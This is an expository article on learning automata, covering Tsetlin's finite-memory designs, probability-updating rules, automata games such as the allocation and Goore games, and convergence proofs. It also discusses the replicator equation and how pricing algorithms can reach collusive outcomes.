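# Convergence and collusion among independently learning agents: learning automata, games and markets

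## Learning automata, shared environments and the meaning of collusion

A learning automaton is a very simple learner that picks one of a few actions, receives a random reward or penalty, and adjusts its next choice using only that action and response. Researchers have studied such learners since the early 1960s, at first singly and soon afterwards in groups, where each learner's choices affect the others' rewards. The learners in a group do not communicate and have no information that the others exist. They may still reach the joint outcome that is best for all of them, settle where none could do better by changing only its own choices, or fall into a cooperative pattern that nobody arranged.

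Many sellers now leave pricing to software. In simulated markets, pricing programs that learned independently have ended up charging well above the competitive price. Whether this counts as collusion depends partly on the facts and partly on how one defines the word.

Research on learning automata has roots in the United States and the Soviet Union. American psychologists, including Bush and Mosteller, modelled learning in animals as a gradual shift in the probabilities of different responses. The Soviet engineer and mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin modelled it with machines that have a few internal states. He described them in *Certain problems in the behavior of finite automata* (1961) and the longer *Finite automata and models of simple forms of behaviour* (1963). Tsetlin supposed that complex behaviour is a combination of many simple acts, according to *Puppets Without Strings* (Varshavsky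 and Pospelov, 1988), a popular account of the work of Tsetlin's school. He and Krylov soon had the machines play games against each other. Narendra and Thathachar's survey *Learning Automata* (1974) brought the American and Soviet work together and gave the field its name.

### The learning loop

The automaton acts in a random environment, which responds to each action with a reward or a penalty. In the basic model, each action has a penalty probability that the automaton does not know. The environment penalizes the chosen action with that probability and rewards it otherwise, and the automaton then updates and acts again. Narendra and Thathachar compare the automaton to a student facing a multiple-choice question and an unreliable teacher, who sometimes says "wrong" to the right answer but does so less often than for any other answer. Because a single response doesn't show whether an answer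 is right, the student has to keep trying answers.

Varshavsky and Pospelov use an environment with three actions, whose penalty probabilities are 0.9, 0.0001 and 0.8. Choosing among them with equal probability draws a penalty on 57% of plays, while always taking the second action almost never draws one. A learner starts by choosing at random and should learn to always take the second action.

In a common variant, the environment can return any number between 0 and 1 instead of only 0 or 1. This suits profits better, and most update rules still work with small changes.

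### Finite-memory automata

Tsetlin's best-known design, the linear-tactics automaton, gives each action a row of internal states. The automaton repeats an action as long as it is in that action's row. If each row has four states, numbered 1 to 4, a reward moves the automaton one state towards 4, or leaves it in state 4 if it is already there. A penalty moves it one state back, or from state 1 to state 1 of another action's row.

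If this automaton starts in state 2 of the first action in the three-action environment, each play of that action brings a penalty with probability 0.9. After two plays, the automaton has left the row with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, is back in state 2 with probability 0.18, and has reached state 4 with probability 0.01. In Varshavsky and Pospelov's example, an automaton that leaves moves to the third action, where a penalty has probability 0.8 and sends it straight to the second. The second action brings a reward on almost every play, so three plays later the automaton is very probably in state 4. Leaving from there takes at least four penalties, and the probability of four in succession is 0.0001⁴, or 10⁻¹⁶.

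The number of states per action, called the memory depth, determines how many penalties the automaton can take before it tries another action. Granmo (2018) stresses in *The Tsetlin Machine* that the whole memory is a single integer that goes up or down by one. His pattern-recognition system consists of thousands of two-action automata of this type.

### Automata that store probabilities

Automata in the second family keep a probability for each action and choose actions at random according to those probabilities. Varshavsky and Vorontsova introduced this family after noticing that an automaton that updates probabilities can work with fewer states. The rules for updating these probabilities differ in how they use rewards and penalties, and three of them matter here.

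The reward-inaction rule (L_R-I) updates the action probabilities after a reward and leaves them unchanged after a penalty. It has one parameter, the step size b, a number between 0 and 1. After a reward, the probability p of the action just taken becomes p + b(1 − p), and every other probability is multiplied by 1 − b. If the environment's response is a number r between 0 and 1, the rule uses br in place of b, so the change in each probability is proportional to r.

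*A Summary of Some Topics* (Oommen, 2020) works through an update with four actions and a step size of 0.2. The action probabilities start at 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The automaton takes the second action and receives a reward, so the second probability rises to 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44. The others each fall by a fifth, to 0.32, 0.08 and 0.16, which keeps the total at 1.

The reward-penalty rule (L_R-P) treats rewards in the same way but also updates the probabilities after a penalty. In the form given by Armstrong (2026) in *Hierarchical Learning Automata Without a Shared Reinforcement Signal*, it multiplies every action's probability by 1 − b, then divides b equally among all the actions except the one just taken. If Oommen's automaton had received a penalty, its second probability would have fallen from 0.3 to 0.24. The third and fourth would have risen to about 0.15 and 0.23, while the first,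 already large, would have fallen from 0.4 to about 0.39.

A rule with a small penalty (L_R-εP) lies between the two. It takes the full step after a reward and only a small fraction ε of that step after a penalty. This rule is useful because reward-inaction can get stuck. Once the probability of one action is practically 1, the automaton no longer tries the others, and since penalties have no effect, it stays there for good. A slight response to penalties keeps the automaton trying every action.

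### Standards for a single learner

Tsetlin and his successors judged a learner in a fixed environment by comparing its long-run average penalty with two benchmarks, the average penalty from choosing actions at random and the smallest penalty probability of any action. An expedient automaton does better than random choice, and an optimal one attains the smallest penalty probability. An ε-optimal automaton can be brought as close to that minimum as the designer likes with suitable parameters (a deep enough memory, or a small enough step).

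A simple maze shows how much these demands differ. Varshavsky and Pospelov describe a rat that must turn left or right, and gets an electric shock with probability 0.9 in one passage and 0.4 in the other. Choosing at random gives a shock rate of 0.65, and the best possible rate is 0.4. The figures below follow from the three rules when steps are small. For the third rule, the penalty step is a tenth of the reward step.

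| Rule | Response to a penalty | Long-run choice of the better passage | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-inaction | none | all plays, very probably | 0.40 |
| Small penalty | a tenth of the step | about 93% | about 0.44 |
| Reward-penalty | the full step | about 69% | about 0.55 |

Reward-penalty is only expedient. On average it settles where all actions contribute the same number of penalties, so it keeps using the bad passage almost a third of the time. A smaller step reduces the fluctuation around this point but doesn't move it. Removing the response to penalties makes the rule ε-optimal. Narendra and Thathachar thought this significant, and it is a little surprising that a learner does better by ignoring half of its information.

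The first row says "very probably" because reward-inaction can settle on the worse action, although early papers wrongly reported it as optimal. A run of lucky rewards for the worse action can push its probability so close to 1 that the automaton never switches to the better one. Lamberton, Pagès and Tarrès (2004), in *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, give a lower bound on this risk for two actions. If the better action starts with probability x, the worse one is rewarded with probability d, and the step size is b, the automaton settles on the worse action with probability at least (1 − x) raised to the power 1/(bd). With even starting odds and d = 0.6, this bound is about 10% for a step size of 0.5 and about one in 100,000 for a step size of 0.1. The true risk may be higher, but Lamberton and colleagues also proved that it approaches zero as the step size shrinks.

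Reducing the risk of settling on the wrong action takes more plays. In simulations reported in *Improving the Speed of Response of Learning Algorithms Using Multiple Models* (Narendra, Mukhopadhyay and Wang, 2015), a reward-inaction automaton with a step size of 0.015 needed about 500 plays to settle between two actions and about 2,000 to settle among ten. Oommen's claim that no learning automaton is optimal seems right for constant steps, but Lamberton and colleagues found that reward-inaction never fails to find the best action if its step at play n is 1/(n + 1), which meets the definition of optimality. An automaton using that rule loses the ability to react later, since after a thousand plays a single reward barely changes its action probabilities.

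Tsetlin's own automaton has a different weakness. It is ε-optimal only if the best action is penalized at most half the time. Otherwise, the automaton tends to drift towards the exit from whichever action it is using, so it seldom reaches the deeper states and adding more of them helps little. With penalty probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, for instance, each visit to the better action lasts about 5 plays and each visit to the worse one about 1.7, however deep the memory. The average penalty is then 0.65, whereas always choosing the better action would give 0.6. Krinsky corrected this by sending the automaton to the deepest state after any reward. It then leaves an action only after a run of consecutive penalties equal in length to the memory's depth. Such runs are so much rarer for the better action that, with enough depth, the automaton chooses it nearly all the time. Krylov's version tosses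 a coin after each penalty to decide whether to move towards the exit. Both designs are ε-optimal in every fixed environment.

### Several learners, one environment

All of these guarantees assume that the penalty probabilities are fixed, which is no longer true once a second learner enters. For example, two sellers, A and B, might each set a high or a low price every period without seeing what the other charges. The table gives their expected payoffs, with A's first. Each number can also be read as the probability that the seller receives a reward in that period.

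| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| **A prices high** | 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 1 |
| **A prices low** | 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

If B prices high with probability q, A expects 0.75q from the high price and 0.25 + 0.75q from the low one. The low price is better by 0.25 whatever B does, but both expectations rise with q, which changes as B learns. Suppose that early on B prices high 90% of the time and A mostly does too, so A's high price is rewarded 67.5% of the time. Later both have drifted to the low price. B now prices high only 10% of the time, and A's low price is rewarded 32.5% of the time. The low price was always the better choice for A, yet in A's own record the high price earned about twice as much. A learner that knows nothing of B can't tell whether its rewards fell because it changed its price or because B did.

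Hassan, Oommen and Yazidi (2022), in *Adaptive Learning with Artificial Barriers Yielding Nash Equilibria in General Games*, study learners in this position. Each learner observes only its own reward or penalty and may have no information that an opponent exists. For A, B is just part of a changing environment.

This undermines the single-learner standards. Narendra and Thathachar warn that ε-optimal rules tend to lock onto an action in a slowly changing environment and so lose the ability to follow the change. For finite-memory automata, greater depth is no longer always better. Varshavsky and Pospelov report computer experiments in which two environments with reversed penalty probabilities alternated at random, and the best memory depth depended on the switching rate. Adding more automata makes learning harder, because each automaton's random choices add noise to the responses the others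 receive. Granmo notes that in large teams of Tsetlin automata, this noise ends up requiring an unlimited number of states per automaton and makes learning impractically slow.

So "the best action" no longer gives a fixed target, and game theory supplies two replacements. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In the sellers' game the only one is for both to price low: a seller who switched to the high price would fall from 0.25 to 0. The collective optimum is the combination with the highest total payoff, which here means both pricing high, for a total of 1.5 against 1 when one undercuts and 0.5 when both price low. It is not an equilibrium, since either seller could go from 0.75 to 1 by undercutting. A game like this, in which each player gains by defecting and yet all are better off if all cooperate, is a social dilemma. (For the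 sellers, that is. Their customers would see it differently.)

Neither the equilibrium nor the optimum is defined in terms of learning, so we can't tell from the definitions alone whether automata that have never seen the payoff table will reach either one or end up somewhere else. For reward-inaction learners with small steps, though, a convergence theorem links the points where they can settle to the Nash equilibria.

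### Three things called collusion

Suppose the two sellers charge the high price month after month. People who call this collusion may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim of collusion concerns only the outcome, a price or profit that stays above the one-shot Nash equilibrium level, whatever the cause. Researchers commonly measure it on a scale from 0 at the equilibrium price to 1 at the monopoly price. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) adds the condition that some third party, such as the buyers, must be worse off than at the equilibrium. Two reward-inaction automata can produce such an outcome by accident. If a large learning step and a few early rewards lock both of them onto the high price, they will charge it forever, although either would gain by undercutting the other. Some economists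 call collusion "spurious" when no punishment sustains the high prices. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) applies the term to algorithms that take no account of past prices.

A collusive strategy keeps prices high by punishing a rival who undercuts. The textbook example is the trigger strategy: price high until anyone prices low, then price low forever. In the sellers' game, undercutting a trigger strategy gains 0.25 once and costs 0.5 in every later period. If a seller values each period at δ times the one before, undercutting does not pay so long as 0.25 ≤ 0.5δ/(1 − δ), which means δ must be at least one third. The threat is also credible, because once both sellers price low, neither gains by switching to the high price. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) requires both that a collusive strategy respond to departures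 from a set path and that the response make departing unprofitable. In the paper's simulations, pricing programs cut their prices after a rival undercut them and then returned to the high price. This looks like punishment, but a rival who chose the most profitable deviation would still have gained from it.

A plain learning automaton cannot follow a trigger strategy because it never sees its rival's price. When the rival undercuts it, the automaton receives a run of penalties and may abandon the high price. But a run of bad luck may have the same effect, and nothing in the design makes the reaction strong enough to deter undercutting. Learners that observe past prices can follow a trigger strategy, and much of the dispute over pricing algorithms is about what such learners have actually learned.

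The third sense is legal. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes in its literature survey, and courts and statutes determine what counts as one. Two managers who agree by telephone to price high, and then both cheat, have made an agreement but don't reach a collusive outcome. If two sellers each adopt a trigger strategy without communicating, their strategies and the outcome are collusive even though they have no agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is lawful under the current legal theory, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026).

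## Analyses and simulations of finite-memory automata in groups

Tsetlin's group asked whether automata that see only their own rewards and penalties could share scarce opportunities. *On games for automata* (Krylov and Cetlin, 1963) proposed a definition of a game between automata ("Cetlin" is an older spelling of Tsetlin). *Example of a game of many identical automata* (Ginsburg, Krylov and Tzetlin, 1964) simulated a game with many players on a computer. Varshavsky and Pospelov describe later games in which a longer memory increases the whole group's rewards, and others in which it reduces everyone's rewards.

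### The allocation game

Varshavsky and Pospelov introduce the problem with Ilf and Petrov's comic novel *The Little Golden Calf*, in which thirty-four swindlers all pose as children of the same revolutionary hero. If two of them called on the same official, they would ruin each other's story, so they meet in Moscow and divide the country into districts by lot. This market-sharing agreement fails when one swindler, Panikovsky, draws a poor district and later crosses its border.

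In the allocation game, ten players each choose a district. One district yields 100 roubles a month and each of the others yields 40. Players in the same district split its yield equally, and there are more districts than players. Suppose two players share the rich district and the other eight have a poor one each. The two sharing earn 50 each and would get at most 40 elsewhere, while a third player joining them would get 33. No player gains by moving, so this is a Nash equilibrium, or "Nash point", with a total yield of 420 roubles. With twelve poor districts there are 898,128,000 such points, which differ only in which players occupy which districts.

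The best total is 460 roubles, with one player alone in the rich district and nine in poor ones. This arrangement isn't stable, because any of the nine can move to the rich district and earn 50 roubles instead of 40. The player already there then loses 50.

An agreement could prevent this. The occupant could pay a rival at least 10 roubles a month to stay away, or the two could take turns and average 70 each. All ten players could also pay their earnings into a common fund and divide it equally. A player who crowds into the rich district then lowers the total by 40 roubles and his own share by 4. The arrangement with the highest total thus becomes an equilibrium, which Varshavsky and Pospelov call a Moore point. They add that taking turns and pooling both require trust, and that running a fund costs money.

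Automata need random rewards and penalties instead of fixed sums. If a reward is worth 200 roubles and a penalty costs 200, an automaton averages 100 roubles when it is rewarded on 75% of plays and 40 when it is rewarded on 60%. According to Varshavsky and Pospelov, the automata's average income rises with memory depth towards the Nash value of 42 roubles. With a common fund it rises towards 46, but below a certain memory depth the automata earn less with the fund than without it.

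The fund weakens the link between what an automaton does and what it receives. Suppose two automata share a poor district, at 20 roubles each, and one moves to an empty district. Without a fund, its income doubles to 40 roubles and its chance of a reward rises from 55% to 60%. With a fund, the same move adds only 4 roubles to its share and raises its chance of a reward by one percentage point. An automaton that changes its action after one or two penalties can't detect a difference that small. Varshavsky and Pospelov compare the automaton to a worker at a chemical plant who reads a novel for two months instead of watching her gauges and still gets the plant-wide bonus. When she finishes the novel and starts watching the gauges, that month's bonus is cancelled for reasons unrelated to her.

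Tsetlin called this "the negative effect of levelling and inadequate consciousness". Varshavsky and Pospelov think "ability" is a better word than "consciousness". They conclude that rewarding everyone for the group's result helps only if each member's decision-making is complex enough.

The group also recovers when a player leaves, as the remaining players redistribute themselves until the empty place is the least profitable one. In *Some Examples of Simulation of the Collective Behavior of Automata*, Ginzburg and Tsetlin (1965) studied the reliability of such groups and used automata to allocate a computer's resources in a simple case.

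### Two sites and a hundred workers

In the distribution game, unlike the allocation game, a district's yield depends on how many people work it. In Varshavsky and Pospelov's example, 100 workers choose between two timber sites. If X workers are at site A and Y at site B, the sites pay out totals of 400X − 0.02X³ and 280Y − 0.4Y² roubles. Each worker at A therefore earns 400 − 0.02X² and each worker at B earns 280 − 0.4Y. The table gives recomputed values for the main cases, since the book's are rounded.

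| Workers at A and B | Income at A | Income at B | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 (Nash point) | 272.00 | 272.00 | 27,200 | 272.00 |
| 63 and 37 (simplest automata) | 320.62 | 265.20 | 30,011 | 300.11 |
| 51 and 49 (best total) | 347.98 | 260.40 | 30,507 | 305.07 |

At the Nash point, a worker who moves from A to B loses 40 kopeks, and so does each of the 20 already there. The 79 left at A gain 3.18 roubles each, about 251 in all. The group would be 243 roubles richer overall, but the worker who has to move would lose money. At the best split, a worker at B is tempted to move to A, where they could earn about 86 roubles more.

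To turn this into a game for automata, Varshavsky and Pospelov make a reward worth 400 roubles and a penalty cost 400. If a and b are the shares of the group at the two sites, the penalty probability is 0.25a² at A and 0.15 + 0.05b at B. The simplest automaton has a memory depth of one, so it changes site after every penalty. A large group of them comes to rest when as many leave A as leave B:

0.25a² × a = (0.15 + 0.05b) × b

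The solution is a ≈ 0.63, which Varshavsky and Pospelov call the Antos point. About six workers move in each direction on every play, so the number at each site stays roughly constant.

Site A still pays 55 roubles more than B at this point. The simplest automata hardly exploit the difference: they stay at A for about 10 plays on average and at B for about 6. A deeper memory magnifies it. For Tsetlin's linear-tactics automaton with memory depth n, penalty probability q and reward probability p = 1 − q, the average stay is ((p/q)ⁿ − 1)/(p − q) plays. The group rests where the numbers at the two sites are in proportion to the average stays, which gives these results for a large group:

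| Memory depth | Workers at A and B | Average income | Average stay at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 and 37 | 300 | 10 plays |
| 2 | 68 and 32 | 295 | 76 plays |
| 4 | 72 and 28 | 289 | about 2,600 plays |
| 10 | 76 and 24 | 281 | about 67 million plays |
| no limit | 80 and 20 | 272 | no limit |

Automata with deep memory stay many times longer at the better site than at the other, even when the penalties differ only slightly. They crowd into the better site until nearly all of the difference is gone, which brings the group close to the Nash point, where incomes at both sites are equal. Deeper memory therefore makes each automaton better at finding the better-paid site but lowers the group's income. The simplest automata stay above the Nash income indefinitely, without punishing or even perceiving one another, because they are too crude to take full advantage of site A. Under the definitions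 used for the two sellers, this is a collusive outcome reached without a collusive strategy.

With other payoffs, deeper memory has the opposite effect. Suppose site A pays each worker a flat 200 roubles, while each of the Y workers at B earns 400 − 10Y. Total income is highest with 10 workers at B, when the average is 210 roubles. At the Nash point, 20 work at B and the average is 200. The simplest automata put about 36 at B and average only about 142. Deeper memory moves the group from 36 towards 20, and everyone gains. Depth shifts a group from its Antos point towards its Nash point, so whether it raises income depends on where the best split lies. When the best split is between the two points, some intermediate depth reaches it without a common fund.

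### Funds, taxes and exchanges

With a common fund, everybody faces the same penalty probability wherever they work. The simplest automata therefore leave both sites at the same rate and end up evenly divided, whatever the payoffs are. In the timber example this makes little difference, since an even split yields 305.00 roubles each and the best split yields 305.07. But with the flat wage at A, an even split would mean that the 50 workers at B lose 100 roubles each, and the group's average would fall from 142 roubles to 50.

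Varshavsky and Pospelov suggest a tax as an alternative. Moving a fixed sum from one site's total to the other's changes where the automata settle but not which split is best. They propose moving 2,250 roubles from site A to site B. At a 50/50 split, this costs each worker at A 45 roubles and gives each worker at B 45 more, so everyone earns 305. The simplest automata settle there, with a total 7 roubles below the best possible. A transfer of about 2,094 roubles would bring them to 51 and 49. Since the two incomes are equal at 50/50, that split is now a Nash point too, and memory depth no longer matters. But someone at the centre has to know the payoffs well enough to set the tax.

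Random exchanges can equalize incomes without a fund or a tax. If the swindlers had agreed to swap districts whenever two of them met, each would in time have worked every district about equally often. A swap doesn't change how many swindlers occupy a district, so a good initial allocation would survive. When automata in the distribution game swap places in random pairs, the simplest stay at the Antos point, while those with deeper memory approach the best total. Varshavsky and Pospelov report that at every memory depth these automata earn at least as much as in either the ordinary or the common-fund game, though they take just as long to get there.

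With copying, an automaton that is about to change its action adopts the action of a randomly chosen partner. If there are two sites, the flow from A to B is the share at A, times the penalty probability at A, times the chance that the partner is at B, which is the share at B. The reverse flow has the same form, with the sites exchanged. Both products contain the same two shares, which cancel, so the flows balance only at the Nash point, where the penalty probabilities are equal. Copying thus takes automata with a memory depth of one to a point that ordinary automata approach only as memory grows without limit. Moving to the Nash point would raise the average from 142 to 200 roubles in the flat-wage example but lower it from 300 to 272 in the timber example. Automata that swap or copy are also no longer independent learners in the strict sense, since each one's action affects its partner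 directly.

A fund can also be local. Varshavsky and Pospelov arrange players in a ring, where each chooses A or B and its payoff depends on its own choice and those of its two neighbours. A player that matches only its left neighbour receives 10, one that matches only its right neighbour receives 2, one that matches neither receives 0, and one that matches both loses 2. The best pattern is AABB repeated round the ring, which averages 6, but it is unstable because a player receiving 2 can get 10 by switching. The only stable pattern, ABAB, averages 0. If each player instead receives the average payoff of itself and its two neighbours, the AABB pattern becomes stable, because switching lowers that average from 22/3 to 8/3 for a player that contributes 2 and from 14/3 to 0 for one that contributes 10. Because only three players share each fund, a player's own choice still has a fairly visible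 effect on what it receives.

All these games assume that every automaton takes part in every play. Butrimenko (1967), in *Games of Automata Possessing Different Activities*, dropped that assumption and gave a local way of organizing the game under which the whole group still behaves suitably.

### The Goore game

A distribution game with a common fund is an example of the Goore game. Every player chooses between two actions, say yes and no. The number of players choosing yes determines a reward probability, and this probability is the same for everyone, whichever action they chose. The players see neither the count nor the rule that links it to the reward. Their task is to reach the most rewarding count. (Reward-inaction learners can play this game too.)

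Since all players face the same penalty probability, the same proportion switches from yes to no as from no to yes. On average, the group therefore drifts towards an even division, even if that is the worst one possible. But random departures from this average carry the group through many different numbers of yes choices, and it stays longer at those where penalties are rare. The ratio of time spent at a good number to time spent at a bad one grows exponentially with memory depth. Varshavsky and Pospelov warn that a calculation using only averages would miss this and predict that automata of any memory depth remain evenly divided.

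The number of possible combinations of choices works against this. In one example, ten players are each penalized, by separate draws, with probability 0.1 when exactly two choose yes and 0.3 otherwise. Only 45 of the 1,024 possible combinations have exactly two yeses. For deep memories, the time a group spends in one combination is roughly proportional to the average stay at that penalty probability. To have exactly two yeses half the time, the players need stays there about 22 times as long as elsewhere, which takes a memory depth of three. The table extends the example to larger groups in which the best number of yeses is still a fifth of the players.

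| Players | Other combinations for each best one | Memory depth needed | Average stay at the best count | Average stay elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 3 | 910 plays | 29 plays |
| 20 | 215 | 5 | about 74,000 plays | 170 plays |
| 40 | 14,300 | 8 | about 54 million plays | about 2,200 plays |

At a fixed memory depth, income falls as the group grows. With a depth of five, ten players would spend about 95% of their time at the best count, twenty would spend 67%, and forty only 3%.

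The last column shows the drawback of a deeper memory. Automata that hold on to a good combination also hold on to bad ones. A group of forty has to wait through many bad combinations, and most departures from them pull it back towards twenty yeses. Varshavsky and Pospelov point out that conditions may have changed by the time the group reaches a good combination, so that the search has to begin again. They consider a common fund suitable for small groups but hopeless for a group as large as a whole workshop.

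Copying helps here because it removes the drift towards an even division. According to Varshavsky and Pospelov, automata that copy random partners earn as much as ordinary ones with twice the memory depth and converge at least as fast as ordinary ones with the same depth.

### Asymptotic analysis and Gurvich's correction

A game between automata is a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. The two sellers from the earlier example form a small Markov chain if each has a memory depth of one. When both price high, each switches with probability 0.25. When one undercuts, the other earns nothing and always switches to the low price. When both price low, each switches with probability 0.75, so they return to the high price together 56% of the time. In the long run, both price high on 41% of plays, both price low on 32%, and they differ on the rest.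 Their average payoff is 0.52, about twice the Nash payoff of 0.25, although neither sees the other's price.

Larger games soon become unmanageable, because the chain needs a separate state for every combination of the automata's internal states. Ten automata with two actions and a memory depth of five have ten billion joint states. Volkonskii (1965), in *Asymptotic Properties of the Behavior of Elementary Automata in a Game*, showed that when memories are deep, a chain that records only the players' current actions approximates the game. This reduces the ten-automaton example to 1,024 states. Volkonskii applied the method to a game of two automata and to the Goore game, and the calculation for ten, twenty and forty players relies on the same kind of simplification.

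In a later analysis of the Goore game, *Об играх непрерывных автоматов* ("On games of continuous automata"), Gergit (1967) assumed that memory grows without limit as the number of players grows. This is consistent with larger groups needing deeper memories. Tung and Kleinrock (1996) also analysed the game in *Using finite state automata to produce self-optimization and self-control*, where they gave a general method for analysing groups of finite-state automata.

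Gurvich (1975), in *Method for asymptotic investigation of games between automata*, developed another reduction to small Markov chains. It applies to any family of automata whose performance approaches the optimum as memory grows, and it describes games with directed graphs. Gurvich also reported disproving a "slowness hypothesis" and the "solution of appointment games and games with a common cashier" (apparently allocation games and games with a common fund). The English abstract does not define the hypothesis or explain which solution was wrong.

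None of this affects the equilibria or the totals, which follow directly from the payoffs. Gurvich's method deals with very deep memories, so the claims most in doubt are that, as memory deepens in the allocation game, income tends to the Nash value, or to the best total when there is a common fund. Varshavsky and Pospelov still stated both claims in the 1984 Russian edition of their book, nine years after Gurvich's paper. It is safest to read these claims as descriptions of simulated groups, which necessarily had limited memories. In *A simplest model for choice of action under uncertainty* (Gurvich, 1976), an "estimating" automaton with a different design behaves much like the linear-tactics automaton in allocation games, so the correct limit, whatever it is, probably doesn't depend on the details of Tsetlin's automaton.

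## Proofs for games in general: where reward-inaction learners can settle

Tsetlin's school studied one game at a time. In *Decentralized Learning of Nash Equilibria in Multi-Person Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information*, Sastry, Phansalkar and Thathachar (1994) proved a theorem for any game with finitely many players and actions. They showed that automata that store probabilities and follow the reward-inaction rule can settle stably only at Nash equilibria when their steps are small. The theorem does not establish whether the learners settle at all. It also describes the limit as the step size shrinks to zero, and learners with a fixed step can end up at points that are ruled out in that limit.

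### The game and the update

On each play, every one of N players picks an action at random, using its own current probabilities. Each then receives a random payoff between 0 and 1, whose distribution depends on what everybody did. As before, the players don't know these distributions and see only their own actions and payoffs. All of them then apply the reward-inaction update, written here for a player's whole list of probabilities:

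p(k+1) = p(k) + b r(k) (e − p(k))

Here p(k) is the list of a player's action probabilities at play k, r(k) is its payoff, and e is a list with a 1 for the action just taken and a 0 for every other. Suppose the two sellers from the earlier example each start with a probability of 0.5 for each price, and b = 0.1. If both price high, each receives 0.75 and raises its probability of pricing high to 0.5 + 0.075 × 0.5 = 0.5375. If A undercuts B, A receives 1 and raises its probability of pricing low to 0.55, while B receives nothing and stays at 0.5.

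Economists call this rule Cross learning, after Cross's 1973 model, in which the step size is 1 and the payoff alone determines how far the probabilities move.

### From random steps to the replicator equation

Take one player and one of its actions, q. Let x_q be the probability that the player chooses q, and let h_q be the expected payoff of q given the other players' current probabilities. Let H be the player's average payoff, the sum of x_s h_s over all its actions s.

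With probability x_q the player takes action q, and x_q then rises by b h_q (1 − x_q) on average. With probability x_s it takes some other action s, and x_q falls by b h_s x_q on average. Adding up the cases gives the expected change in one play:

b [x_q (1 − x_q) h_q − x_q × (sum of x_s h_s over the other actions)] = b x_q (h_q − H)

If one play counts as b units of time, the mean dynamics are

dx_q/dt = x_q (h_q − H)

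An action's probability, q, rises when the action earns more than the player's current average and falls when it earns less. The average matters even though the player never computes it, because every reward for another action lowers q.

The actual probabilities also jump randomly, by at most b on each play. A stretch of time T contains T/b plays. Random deviations partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of plays, to about b × √(T/b) = √(bT). This goes to zero with b, while the systematic movement over the same time stays the same size. When b is small, the learners' probabilities therefore stay close to the solution of the differential equation.

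Biologists call this equation the replicator equation. For them, x_q is the share of a population that belongs to type q, and h_q is that type's reproductive success. A game with N learners corresponds to N populations. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, made the connection in economics. They started from Bush and Mosteller's model of animal learning and offered the result as a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory.

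Other learning rules also lead to the replicator equation. Sato, Akiyama and Crutchfield, in *Stability and Diversity in Collective Adaptation*, derived it for learners that keep a running total of the rewards from each action and favour actions with high totals, provided the totals never fade. But learning rules that share this limit don't necessarily behave alike at realistic step sizes. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three step-by-step models with this limit and find that they can behave very differently even in symmetric two-player, two-action games.

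### The four parts of the theorem

A point is stationary if the mean dynamics do not move the players away from it. Sastry and colleagues proved four statements about such points.

1. **Every combination of pure actions is stationary.** If a player takes one action with certainty, that action's payoff is the player's average, so h_q − H = 0. Every other action has probability zero, and the factor x_q keeps it there.
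2. **Every Nash equilibrium is stationary, including mixed ones.** At an equilibrium, all the actions a player uses must earn the same, or the player would gain by dropping the worse ones. Each of them then earns exactly H.
3. **Stationary points that are not Nash equilibria are unstable.** At such a point, the actions in use earn the same, but some player has an unused action that would earn more. Its advantage is still at least some positive amount g everywhere close by. Once the action has any probability at all, that probability grows at least as fast as e^(gt), and the players leave the neighbourhood.
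4. **Strict Nash equilibria in pure actions attract all nearby paths.** "Strict" means that a player who changes alone loses something. Close to such a point, every alternative action earns less than the average, so its probability shrinks exponentially.

The theorem treats all strict equilibria alike, whatever they pay. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, gives the example of a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation pays best but is risky. Two players receive 5 each if both choose A and 4 each if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 1 and the other gets 3. Both matching combinations are strict equilibria. Dividing the payoffs by 5 to fit the theorem, and letting y be the probability that the other player chooses A, a player's own probability x of choosing A follows

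dx/dt = x (1 − x) (y − 0.6)

Two players who start at even odds both drift towards B and end with a payoff of 4 instead of 5. They reach the better equilibrium if both start with a probability of A above 0.6. If both start at exactly 0.6, they are at a mixed equilibrium, which is stationary, but even the smallest disturbance can send them towards either of the other two equilibria.

Sastry and colleagues left open whether mixed equilibria can attract the learners, and they could not rule out paths that never settle, such as endless cycles. The mean dynamics suggest that mixed equilibria do not attract the learners. *Mutation-bias learning* (Bauer, West and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier result that the replicator equation with several populations has no asymptotically stable equilibrium at which every action keeps a positive probability. Cycles do occur, notably when the players'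 interests are opposed.

### A condition that guarantees convergence

Sastry and colleagues also gave a condition that excludes cycles. Suppose there is a single function F of all the players' probabilities whose slope in each direction is proportional to the matching payoff: for player i and action q, ∂F/∂x_iq = c_i h_iq, with a positive constant c_i for each player. Under the mean dynamics, F then changes at the rate

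dF/dt = sum over players of c_i × [sum over actions of x_iq (h_iq − H_i)²]

The inner sum is the variance of the payoffs among the actions the player is using, so it is never negative and is zero only when all those actions earn the same payoff. F therefore keeps rising until the players reach a stationary point, so they cannot cycle. If every action starts with a positive probability, that point is a Nash equilibrium.

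Game theorists call F a potential function. When all players receive the same payoff, F can be the expected payoff. The condition can also be loosened to cover more games. Adding the same amount to the slopes for all of one player's actions doesn't affect the argument, because the mean dynamics depend only on payoff differences.

With that slack, the condition covers the timber game from the previous section. Reward-inaction workers with small steps should therefore drift to its Nash point, where the group earns less than Tsetlin's simplest automata do. Small steps have the same effect here as deep memory, because both make each learner sensitive to small differences in income.

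The sellers' game also has a potential function. Let x and y be the probabilities that A and B price high. A seller always earns 0.25 less by pricing high than by pricing low, so we can use F = −0.25 (x + y). F rises from −0.5 when both price high to 0 when both price low, while the sellers' total payoff falls from 1.5 to 0.5. Both learners move in the direction that increases F, but F doesn't measure how well off they are.

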